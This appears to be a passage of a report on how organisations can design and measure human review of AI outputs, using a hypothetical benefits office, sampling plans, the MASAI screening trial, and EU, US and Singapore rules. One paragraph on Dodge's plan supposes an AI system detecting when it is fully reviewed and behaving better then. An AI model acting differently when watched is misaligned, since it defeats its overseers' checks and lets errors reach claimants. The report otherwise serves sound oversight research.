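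The estimate assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose 24 of the 32 errors are visible on the screen, and the other 8 can be found only by phoning the employer, which neither reviewer does. Both reviewers find the same 24, so the formula gives a total of 24, and the office wrongly concludes that its reviewers catch every error.

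Ghanem analyses the same problem for an AI system and its checker. Applied to two reviewers, the chance that both miss an error is

(first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far their misses coincide. With miss rates of 25% each and no covariance, both miss about 6% of errors. In the phone-call example they both miss 25%. The overlap method therefore usually gives a minimum for the number of missed errors. Pairing reviewers with different training should make it more accurate, as should having a third person settle disagreements, so that one reviewer's false alarm doesn't count as the other's miss.

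The office can also give reviewers a file they have seen before, without telling them. If someone approves a decision in March and rejects it in May, at least one verdict was wrong, but two matching verdicts may both be wrong.

### Complaints, appeals and reversals

People find some errors only after review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record what kind of human review each output had, how serious any defects were, and whether people found them during review, after it, or once the output was in use.

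These records are worth keeping, but they overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the benefits office makes 400 errors in a month, its reviewers correct 240, and appeals reveal another 30. Using its records, the office would calculate that review caught 240 of 270 errors, or 89%. The true figure is 60%, because the records omit the 130 errors that nobody has discovered.

Appeals have other biases besides missing most overpayments. The most recent months look best because many appeals haven't arrived yet, and some appeals succeed because of new evidence rather than something a reviewer missed. A sudden rise in reversals is still a good reason to investigate.

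A randomised comparison would be stronger evidence. If 500 decisions a day are risky enough to review and the office can read only 300, it could choose at random which borderline cases to review. A few months later, staff could investigate equal numbers of reviewed and unreviewed borderline cases and compare how many people the decisions in each group had harmed, and how badly. This comes closest to Gaube and colleagues' definition of effective oversight as reducing harm.

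Such tests take effort, and an organisation may need to repeat them when the AI system or the staff change. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts them with checklists, which take less effort but may lead an organisation to assume without evidence that oversight works.

### Comparing three designs

Once an organisation has estimated its catch rate, it can work out how much a review design achieves:

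share of all errors stopped = share of errors that reach a reviewer × catch rate

Under full review or random sampling, the share of faulty outputs that reaches a reviewer equals, on average, the coverage, which is the share of all outputs reviewed. If reviewers see only flagged exceptions, it equals the recall of the flagging, which is the share of faulty outputs that get flagged.

The benefits office could use its 30 hours in three ways. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of errors in 54 seconds and 90% in six minutes, and flagging recall is 80%:

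| Design | Errors that reach a reviewer | Catch rate | Share of errors stopped | Errors stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 decisions, 54 seconds each | 100% | 30% | 30% | 6 |
| Random 300, six minutes each | 15% | 90% | 13.5% | 2.7 |
| 300 exceptions, six minutes each | 80% | 90% | 72% | 14.4 |

These catch rates are more generous than the 19% and 75% used earlier, but the order is the same with either pair.

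Other assumptions could change the order. Reviewing exceptions stops more errors than quick full review only if flagging recall is above 33%, since 33% × 90% is 30%. Quick full review would come first if reviewers could catch more than 72% of errors in 54 seconds, which is plausible for a missing signature but not for a misread payslip. It would come last if 54 seconds were too short to find any errors. The random sample stops more errors than reviewing exceptions only if flagging recall is below 15%, which would make the flagging worse than chance. The table also gives all errors equal weight, so the order could change if the flagging tends to miss the most harmful ones.

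The office may not need precise figures to choose. Suppose it knows that its exceptions contain about 16 errors a day, and reviewers find 2 errors in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged decisions. Flagging recall could then be anywhere from about 54% to 97%. Even 54% is well above 33%, so the office should choose exception review over quick full review, although it can't yet tell whether exception review stops half of all errors or almost nine in ten.

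## How should designs be combined and adjusted?

A sensible basic combination is an approval gate for outputs that nobody can undo, escalation for other risky outputs, and a random audit of the rest. The gate and the escalation stop errors, and the audit estimates how many get past them.

The benefits office could divide its 300 daily reviews like this:

| Decisions | Number a day | Review | If reviewers run out of time |
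|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a payment | 40 | A person approves each one first | The payment continues |
| Other high-risk decisions | 210 | The office holds them until the end of the next working day | They go out, and the log marks them as unreviewed |
| Everything else | 1,750 | They take effect at once, and reviewers read a random 50 afterwards | Reviewers read the sample late |

Suppose the 250 flagged decisions in the first two rows contain 15 of the day's 20 errors. If the office used all 300 reviews for exceptions, reviewers would see 16 errors. At a 75% catch rate, the audit therefore reduces corrections by less than one a day.

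Reviewers can read the audit sample a few days late because those decisions have already taken effect. But they shouldn't skip it, because a long queue may be a sign that something has gone wrong with the AI system.

When the AI system is an agent, other software has to enforce the gate. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes that developers list in an application's specification the points where it must pause for a person. Separate software would then enforce those pauses, so they don't depend on the agent to stop itself.

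### What 50 audits a day can show

If 5 errors remain among each day's 1,750 unflagged decisions, a daily sample of 50 contains one about every seven days. Over 20 working days, reviewers read 1,000 of these decisions and encounter about three errors. If drift (a change in the AI system's inputs or reliability over time) doubles the remaining errors to 10 a day, they encounter about six in the same period.

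One month's count is weak evidence of the true error rate. Finding three errors in 1,000 audited decisions is compatible with anything from about 1 to 15 errors a day among the unflagged decisions. If the office investigates whenever a month's audit finds six or more errors, it will raise a false alarm about one month in 14 and still miss a doubling of the error rate about half the time. If reviewers catch only 75% of the errors they read, they will notice about two in a normal month and about four after the rate doubles.

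Large jumps in the error rate are much easier to see. If a software update made 5% of the unflagged decisions wrong, a single day's 50 audits would contain two or three errors.

To detect smaller changes, the office needs more audits. With three months of results and an alarm at 14 errors, it would detect a doubling of the error rate about 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. But by then about 300 extra wrong decisions would have gone out. Reading 150 decisions a day would give the same evidence in one month, but it would take half the office's reviewing time. Temporarily increasing audits after each software update is probably a better use of that time.

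Reviewers can learn more from each error by finding out why the system didn't flag it. Planting wrong drafts before the flagging step would test the flagging more directly.

### Dodge's plan

Once the office has this evidence, it needs a rule for acting on it. Otherwise managers may relax review because staff are busy, not because the AI system has improved. Harold Dodge of the Bell Telephone system published a rule for factories in 1943, which Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out along with its successors. Applied to AI outputs, it works like this:

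1. Review every output until i outputs in a row are correct.
2. Then review only a fraction f of the outputs, chosen without bias, for example by taking one at random from every group of 1/f.
3. At the first error in the sample, return to step 1.

Reviewers correct every error they find. If each output has the same probability p of being wrong, the average share of outputs reviewed is

F = f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

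Here (1 − p)^i is the chance that i outputs in a row are all correct. As errors become more common, long runs of correct outputs become rarer, so full review lasts longer.

Suppose reviewers read every output until 100 in a row are error-free (i = 100), then read a random 10% (f = 0.1) until they find an error and return to full review. At a 1% error rate, full review lasts for 173 outputs on average and sampling for the next 1,000, of which reviewers read 100. They therefore read 273 of 1,173 outputs, or about 23%. At a 5% error rate, full review lasts for almost 3,400 outputs and sampling for only 200, so reviewers read about 95%.

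The plan therefore lets fewer errors through when the AI system's error rate is high than when it is moderate. If the system gets 1% of outputs wrong, 0.77% are still wrong after review, but if it gets 5% wrong, only 0.25% are. The share still wrong after review peaks at about 1.1%, when the system's error rate is about 2.1%. Quality engineers call this maximum the **average outgoing quality limit**. An office can set the limit by choosing i and f, without knowing the system's error rate in advance.

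### Enough reviewers, and good ones

Dodge's plan works only if there are enough people to resume full review. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, allows continuous sampling only where there is enough space, equipment and staff at or near the inspection point to inspect everything when required.

The benefits office couldn't meet that condition for all its work. These settings would require about 466 reviews a day even at a 1% error rate, and about 1,900 at 5%. The office could instead use the plan for one type of decision. If it handled 200 renewals a day, it would review about 47 of them at a 1% error rate and 190 at 5%. When the error rate rose to 5%, the office would have to take the extra 143 reviews from the other layers. It could also slow the AI system down until it produced no more than people could read, though a similar slowdown might be costly in a factory.

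The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error they read. When they miss errors, they see longer runs of apparently correct outputs, so the plan returns to sampling sooner. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch only 75% of the errors they read. They then read 84% of outputs instead of 95%, and almost 1.9% of outputs are still wrong after review, over seven times as many as with perfect reviewers. At a 30% catch rate, reviewers read only a third of the outputs. If they approve everything without looking, the plan drops to 10% review after the first 100 outputs and stays there permanently.

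For this reason, an organisation should measure the catch rate before it lets a run of approvals reduce review. The factory standard *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (ASTM, 2021) describes such a check, called "checking inspection", in which someone samples items that have passed full inspection to find out whether the inspectors are effective. It also covers what to do if full inspection goes on for too long.

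### When the error rate changes

Dodge assumed a constant error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the errors that get through if the rate changes, although the limit is different. According to Hryniewicz, it is

(1/f − 1)/(1/f + i)

With i = 100 and f = 0.1, this is 8.2% instead of 1.1%. The worst case occurs when every output is correct during full review and wrong as soon as sampling starts. Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this unrealistic, since it would take an all-knowing "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. That criticism seems fair for a machine tool. An AI system would be closer to the demon if it could detect when people were reading everything and behaved better then, so it is safer to keep the system from detecting which phase it is in.

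Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, describes a plan that doesn't need a constant error rate. The US Census Bureau was using it to control errors in coding and punching cards, which is closer to benefits work than to manufacturing. Reviewers divide the outputs into groups of k and read one at random from each group until they have found m errors. If this took at least N groups, they start again. If it took fewer, say n, they read everything in the next N − n groups before starting again. In the long run, the share of outputs still wrong after review can't exceed

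(k − 1)/k × m/N

With 270 groups of 10 outputs (N = 270, k = 10) and full review starting after the third error (m = 3), the guaranteed limit on the average error rate after review is 1%. If reviewers find their third error in the hundredth group, they read all 1,700 outputs in the remaining 170 groups. Girshick warns that the guarantee covers only the average, and that errors may still be bunched together. Claimants whose decisions come out in a bad week therefore face a higher error rate than the yearly average.

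Some changes should trigger full review before anyone finds an error. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, inspectors also return to full inspection when production stops for more than three operating days, when the items' configuration changes, or when production conditions are no longer stable. For an AI system, such changes could reasonably include a new model version, rewritten instructions or a new type of claim.

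### Less abrupt rules

A single error in the sample sends Dodge's plan back to full review, even if the error rate hasn't changed. Hryniewicz calls this the plan's weakest point, because frequent switching is hard to organise. In 1951, Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed a version that returns to full review only if reviewers find a second error within the next k sampled outputs. With k also set to 100, the two rules compare as follows:

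| Error rate before review | Reviewed, one-error rule | Still wrong, one-error rule | Reviewed, two-error rule | Still wrong, two-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% | 16% | 0.84% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% | 31% | 1.38% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 90% | 0.48% |

At a 1% error rate, the two-error rule saves almost a third of the reviews and lets through slightly more errors. It also returns to full review less than half as often, but it responds more slowly to a sudden collapse in quality. Dodge and Torrey therefore added another version in which reviewers also read the next four outputs after finding an error, and return to full review at once if any of those is wrong.

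Other plans change the amount of review in steps. Under a multi-level plan that Lieberman and Herbert Solomon published in 1955, the sampling rate might fall from one output in 2 to one in 4 and then one in 8 after successive runs of correct outputs, and rise one step after an error. Stricter versions return straight to full review from any level, which protects better against sudden drift.

More recent rules use a running total, or **cumulative sum**, that rises when errors come close together and falls when they are far apart. Review tightens when the total crosses a limit. This uses more of the evidence than a rule based only on the latest error. In examples from Patrick Bourke's 2002 work, cited by Hryniewicz, such a plan switched back to full review much less often than Dodge's plans with the same outgoing quality limit. The benefits office could keep such a total for its 50 daily audits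 instead of waiting for the end of the month.

### Is the evidence fresh enough?

All these rules are based on counting errors, regardless of how old the evidence is. Deng makes a model's permission to act depend on recent evidence. A fraud model can rank payments well, but the bank should let it approve or block them automatically only while recent random audits show that each kind of action is safe enough. Payments without enough evidence go to an analyst.

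Deng first calculates an upper limit on the error rate, p, from

n × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] = ln(1/δ)

where n is the number of audits, q is the share of them that found an error, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. When the audits find no errors and δ is 5%, this gives almost exactly the rule of three. Deng then adds the allowance for the age of the evidence.

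Suppose the benefits office will leave unflagged decisions unread only if it can claim that fewer than 1% are wrong, and assumes that the error rate can rise by 0.1 percentage points a week:

| Audits | Errors found | Upper limit from the sample | Allowance for average age | Rate the office can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 a day for four weeks | 3 | 0.94% | 0.20 points | 1.14% |
| 50 a day for eight weeks | 6 | 0.71% | 0.40 points | 1.11% |
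| 100 a day for four weeks | 6 | 0.71% | 0.20 points | 0.91% |

Only the rate of 100 audits a day is enough. Eight weeks at 50 a day produce as many results, but half are more than a month old. This simplified version tests one group of decisions once. Deng divides δ among all the groups and dates tested, which makes the limits wider.

A wrong guess about drift weakens the guarantee by a known amount. If the error rate can actually rise by 0.3 points a week, evidence that is two weeks old on average supports a limit of 1.4% instead of 1%. Delays also matter because an audit uses an analyst's time immediately, while in fraud work the true answer may arrive only later, through a customer dispute or an investigation.

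Deng's cautious default sends every decision to people if no group has enough evidence. The benefits office can't review all 1,750 decisions a day, so it would have to let the AI system handle fewer decisions until audits had produced enough evidence.

### Drift and backlog at the same time

Drift makes more outputs worth reviewing, which can overload the reviewers just when the office needs them most. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model this situation. Cases arrive at random, each with a risk score, and a controller either lets the AI system decide or sends the case to a team of experts. The AI system switches between normal periods and periods of drift, in which the same score means a higher risk. The controller should escalate a case when

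expected cost of an AI error > cost of a review + cost of the delay it causes

Wang and Rachev prove that the best escalation threshold rises as the queue grows and falls during drift. Their rule is Chow's rule with an added penalty for delay, which grows with the queue.

With an error counted as two hours of lost staff time, the benefits office's normal threshold is 5%. Suppose a backlog adds another six minutes' worth of delay to each review, and drift makes every decision three times as risky as its score:

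| Situation | Escalate scores above |
|---|---|
| Normal | 5% |
| Backlog only | 10% |
| Drift only | 1.7% |
| Backlog and drift | 3.3% |

When both problems occur at once, the office should still escalate more cases than usual, even though a manager responding only to the queue would escalate fewer.

The adjustment has a limit. If 400 decisions a day are too risky to leave unread and reviewers can read only 300, the queue grows by 100 every day, wherever the threshold is set. Wang and Rachev show that beyond a certain combination of workload and drift, no escalation policy can both meet the safety standard and stop the queue from growing indefinitely. The office then has to add reviewers, slow the AI system or switch it off.

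These are mathematical results rather than observations of real teams, and the model makes an important simplification by assuming that drift is always visible to its controller. With 50 audits a day, the benefits office could take months to detect drift, and by then its managers may have raised the threshold in response to the backlog. Until they know whether the system is drifting, they should probably treat an unexplained rise in exceptions as possible drift.

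### One reader or two

The strongest field evidence for matching review to risk comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. The MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women, tested whether an AI system could select which examinations needed a second reader. The system scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher.

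Workload and detection come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results, including **interval cancers**, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one:

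| | AI-supported reading | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

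In the trial, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, matter most because they include cancers that screening missed, while some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's target of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it doesn't prove that interval cancers fell.

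The score concentrated most of the cancers in a small share of examinations. In an interim analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) found that the 7% of examinations scoring 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found, or one cancer for every 14 of these examinations. Among examinations scoring 1 to 7, radiologists had to read about 5,000 to find one cancer.

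MASAI didn't test whether examinations with low scores can go unread, because at least one radiologist read every examination. The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from the scores rather than the marks on the images. It took place at a single reading centre with one AI system, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

The benefits office could apply the same principle by adding a second reviewer for its riskiest cases. Suppose the 25 riskiest exceptions each day contain 5 errors. If the two reviewers didn't tend to miss the same errors, together they would catch about 94% of them, compared with 75% for one reviewer. That is about one more error caught a day. Skipping the 25 least risky exceptions to make time for this would mean about 0.4 fewer corrections a day.

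### Users who change the design themselves

Reviewers often change how they review without any formal rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions.

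Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the agent, which amounts to replacing an approval gate with a veto.

The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't show that the new method is as safe. Users who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up early, and they may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The 9% interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous actions users would stop. Full automatic approval was still off in more than half of experienced users' sessions.

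The same research suggests that requiring approval for irreversible actions need not add much work. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would stop for approval about eight times. A Claude model classified the actions without seeing the customers' full systems, so the true share could be higher, and it will differ between tasks. An organisation could let experienced users turn off approval for reversible actions, but require a manager's agreement before anyone turns it off for irreversible ones.

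## What do laws and professional rules require?

Few rules specify both when people must review outputs and how many they must review. One example is the US requirement to re-examine at least 10% of negative cervical smears before the results go out. Newer rules about AI often leave one or both unspecified.

The table below classifies seven requirements by review cadence and review scope. They come from the EU's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms, and from California and Singapore.

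| Requirement | When people review | What they review |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general duty for high-risk systems | Not fixed, but people must be able to intervene during use | Not fixed |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Before anyone acts on a match | Every such match, by two people |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, on the usual reading | Every decision with legal or similarly significant effects |
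| California, health insurers | Before the insurer refuses care | Every denial, delay or change based on medical necessity |
| FINRA, retail communications | Before use | All, with some exceptions |
| FINRA, correspondence | No approval needed before use | Messages the firm selects by subject and risk |
| Singapore, AI agents (voluntary) | Before the action | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |

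### "Effectively overseen"

The AI Act's general oversight duty applies to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against automation bias, override or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

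These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article doesn't specify how often outputs must be reviewed or what minimum share. An office that reviewed 1% of its refusals a month afterwards would probably fall short, but it is unclear from the text whether reviewing 15% the same day would be enough.

Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers must be *able* to do. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must put oversight into practice. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

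Deployers can organise their own staff, but they have to follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions require a person to check every refusal, the benefits office would have to arrange that. The instructions may therefore determine more about review cadence and scope than the Act does.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight. At the benefits office, such a chart would show five reviewers with the right job titles, but not whether they have enough time to review properly.

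These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and public benefits.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Systems in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. But public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems haven't changed. If the benefits office were in the EU and installed its system in 2026, it could have almost four years before the oversight duties applied.

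### Two people for every match

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This approval gate covers every match that anyone acts on, but it doesn't cover people the system failed to recognise, because those cases produce no match to check.

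The value of a second reviewer depends on the two people working "separately". If each accepts 25% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept about 6% of them. If the second reviewer can see that the first has confirmed the match, that share could be much closer to 25%. A recital in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. That saves staff time, but an operator who already suspects someone may review the match less reliably.

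EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. These are probably among the technology's main uses, so the Act's strictest review rule may not apply in many cases where it matters most.

Police who use biometric identification to search recorded material for a particular suspect must usually request authorisation from a judge or other authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If the request is refused, the police must stop using the system immediately and delete the linked personal data. The authority approves the use of the system in that investigation but doesn't check individual matches.

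### Does a person have to take part in each decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In practice, that can mean a human reviews a decision only after it is made and only if the person asks. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

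As Baum and Laux note, many people read the article as requiring a person in each decision. This reading can make a worse design look more lawful. By the earlier figures, if the benefits office spent 54 seconds on every decision, it would stop fewer than half as many errors as if it read 300 exceptions carefully. But if reviewers read only the exceptions, the AI system alone decides the other 1,700 cases, and the office would need a law that permits this. With quick review of every case, it could at least claim that a person had approved each decision.

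That claim would be weak. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, which someone with no time to open the payslip can't do. On this reading, the office has to hire more reviewers, automate fewer decisions or find a legal basis for the decisions nobody properly reviews.

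A decision can count as automated even when a person has the final say. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's highest court held that a company producing a credit score can itself be making an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends similarly presuming that a decision is automated when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, though as practical advice rather than legal interpretation. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to predict reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool.

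Baum and Laux argue that the AI Act requires an overseer who is prepared and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk, which is different from requiring a person in each decision. Sign-off alone doesn't satisfy the Act because the overseer's role is corrective. A person with a working veto may therefore protect people better than one who routinely approves everything.

The Claude Code experiment, in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, supports them on the last point. But the contrast between the two laws seems less sharp than they suggest. The 2018 guidelines supply much of what they find missing from the wording of Article 22. The AI Act's oversight article also includes an approval gate, the two-person check, so its drafters evidently thought a mandatory sign-off could contribute to oversight.

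Baum and Laux accept that one person can both help make decisions and oversee the process, but warn that this person may lack the distance to check those decisions. An organisation subject to both laws could have one person decide each case that Article 22 covers and someone independent check how well those decisions are being made.

### What California tells doctors to consider

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI when they assess whether care is medically necessary, but the AI tool must not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

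This is an approval gate for exceptions, which here means all decisions that go against the patient. Insurers can probably still let software approve requests, so clinicians can spend their time on the decisions most likely to harm patients. However, the gate won't catch approvals of unsuitable treatments.

The law sets no minimum review time, but its list of what to consider implies one. Press reports put the average review by Cigna's doctors at 1.2 seconds, which is too short to consider a medical history. The law is harder to apply to a doctor who spends a minute reading an AI-written summary and agrees with it, because whether that doctor has considered the patient's history depends on what the summary left out.

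Insurers must also review the tool's performance periodically. The law doesn't fix how often.

### Brokers' advertisements and letters

US brokerage firms have the clearest example of rules that vary cadence and scope by type of output. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts their written messages by audience:

- **Retail communications** reach more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, must approve each one before use. The exceptions include posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products.
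- **Correspondence** reaches 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days. It needs no prior approval. Firms must pick out messages on certain subjects, such as customer complaints, and decide from the risk how much else to read.
- **Institutional communications** go only to institutional investors. A firm may choose not to review them all beforehand, but must then train its staff and check that they follow its procedures.

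Under FINRA's separate supervision rule, just opening correspondence doesn't count as reviewing it. Few rules on AI exclude nominal review so directly.

Review also depends on a firm's record. In their first year, new firms must file advertisements and other widely available material with FINRA at least 10 business days before use. FINRA can impose a similar requirement on an established firm that has departed from FINRA's standards, much as Dodge's plan returns to full review after an error.

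Personalized AI messages make the audience test awkward. If a broker's AI system sends the same recommendation to 26 retail clients, a principal has to approve it first. But if it writes a different recommendation for each of 2,000 clients, each message might count as correspondence and not need prior approval, even though a fault in the system could affect all 2,000 clients.

In July 2026, FINRA proposed ending the general requirement for prior approval of retail communications. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) cites the speed and volume of AI-generated messages among the difficulties with that requirement. Each firm would decide which categories need approval, based on factors such as the product's complexity and the experience of whoever prepared the message. Firms that didn't review everything beforehand would need training, surveillance and follow-up, and all firms would have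 to keep evidence that they carried out their procedures. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026, and changes to FINRA's rules normally need approval from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

The notice includes unusual evidence on how well prior approval works. From 2023 to 2025, firms filed 1,315 communications that compared investment funds using rankings or comparisons the firms had created themselves. Of these, 176 (about 13%) didn't comply with the rules. A principal should already have approved every one, because firms need that approval before they file. The figures don't show how serious the faults were. They also don't show what share of faulty drafts the principals caught, because nobody reported how many they stopped.

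FINRA calls this rate relatively low and proposes letting firms file such material up to 10 business days after first use. If the volume and error rate stayed the same, about 59 faulty communications a year could reach investors before FINRA saw them.

The notice also shows that a probation period can run out before there is much to review. Roughly 60% of firms that filed in their first year waited at least 91 business days to do so, over a third of that year. FINRA wants the year to start with the first filing instead. An office testing a new AI system could avoid the same problem by measuring the trial in outputs rather than weeks.

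### Checkpoints for AI agents

FINRA has published suggestions about AI agents but no fixed review requirement. *GenAI*, from its 2026 oversight report, advises firms to consider where to have a "human in the loop" and how to track and restrict agents' actions. Firms decide how often people review the agents' work and how much of it they review.

The next edition of FINRA's oversight report came out on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, the edition's suggested practices include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut agents down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. Blocking that access would exclude agents that execute trades with varying levels of human oversight, a use FINRA had described earlier in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*.

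Singapore has given more detailed advice on when an agent should stop for approval. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which recommends checkpoints before high-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive data, and before irreversible ones, such as making a payment. Unusual behaviour can also require approval, and users can set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase amount.

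The first two kinds of checkpoint depend on fixed rules, which an organisation can test before the agent starts work. Checkpoints triggered by unusual behaviour depend on a system to flag it, and that system will miss some. The framework also advises organisations to make approval requests easy to understand and to audit regularly whether human oversight works, but it doesn't set a catch rate for those audits to check against.

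### Should the rules contain numbers?

None of these AI rules sets a minimum review time, a required catch rate or a maximum workload per reviewer. Regulators have set such numbers in other fields. US laboratory staff may screen no more than 100 cervical smears a day, and EU airports must retrain screeners who score too low on planted threats. Both rules cover narrow, repetitive tasks, so the same number can work reasonably well at many sites.

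AI outputs vary widely, which is the best reason for laws not to set specific numbers for review. Breast-screening readers needed a median of 36 seconds per case, while a careful benefits review takes six minutes. A legal minimum of two minutes would waste the screening readers' time and let benefits reviewers skim. Baum and Laux add that nobody has an objective standard for "safe enough", and that effectiveness depends on the combination of technology, person and setting.

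Organisations can also meet a review quota without reviewing well. Some laboratories reread the required 10% of smears and found almost no errors. Rules can become impractical too, as FINRA now argues about prior approval.

A vague duty, however, gives an advantage to firms that spend the least on meeting it. A firm that pays for careful review has higher costs than a competitor that only assigns oversight roles on paper, and a regulator will struggle to prove that the competitor's oversight is ineffective if nobody has measured it. The EDPS warns that rules based on simplistic assumptions about oversight can leave organisations with unclear or insufficiently detailed duties. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments, and without further guidance most organisations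 will probably choose checklists.

A reasonable compromise would be to require deployers to measure their review process without setting levels they must meet. Each deployer could record how many outputs need review, how long a careful review takes, how many reviewing hours it has, and what share of planted errors its reviewers catch. An inspector could then see, without a legal threshold, that an office with 30 reviewing hours can't do 200 hours of review. Small teams need longer to measure a catch rate, so regulators might require that measurement only for larger or riskier systems.

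The EU could still do this without amending the Act. The Digital Omnibus requires the European Commission's guidelines to cover both Article 14 and Article 26, and the Commission could use them to ask deployers for these figures before the first duties apply in December 2027.
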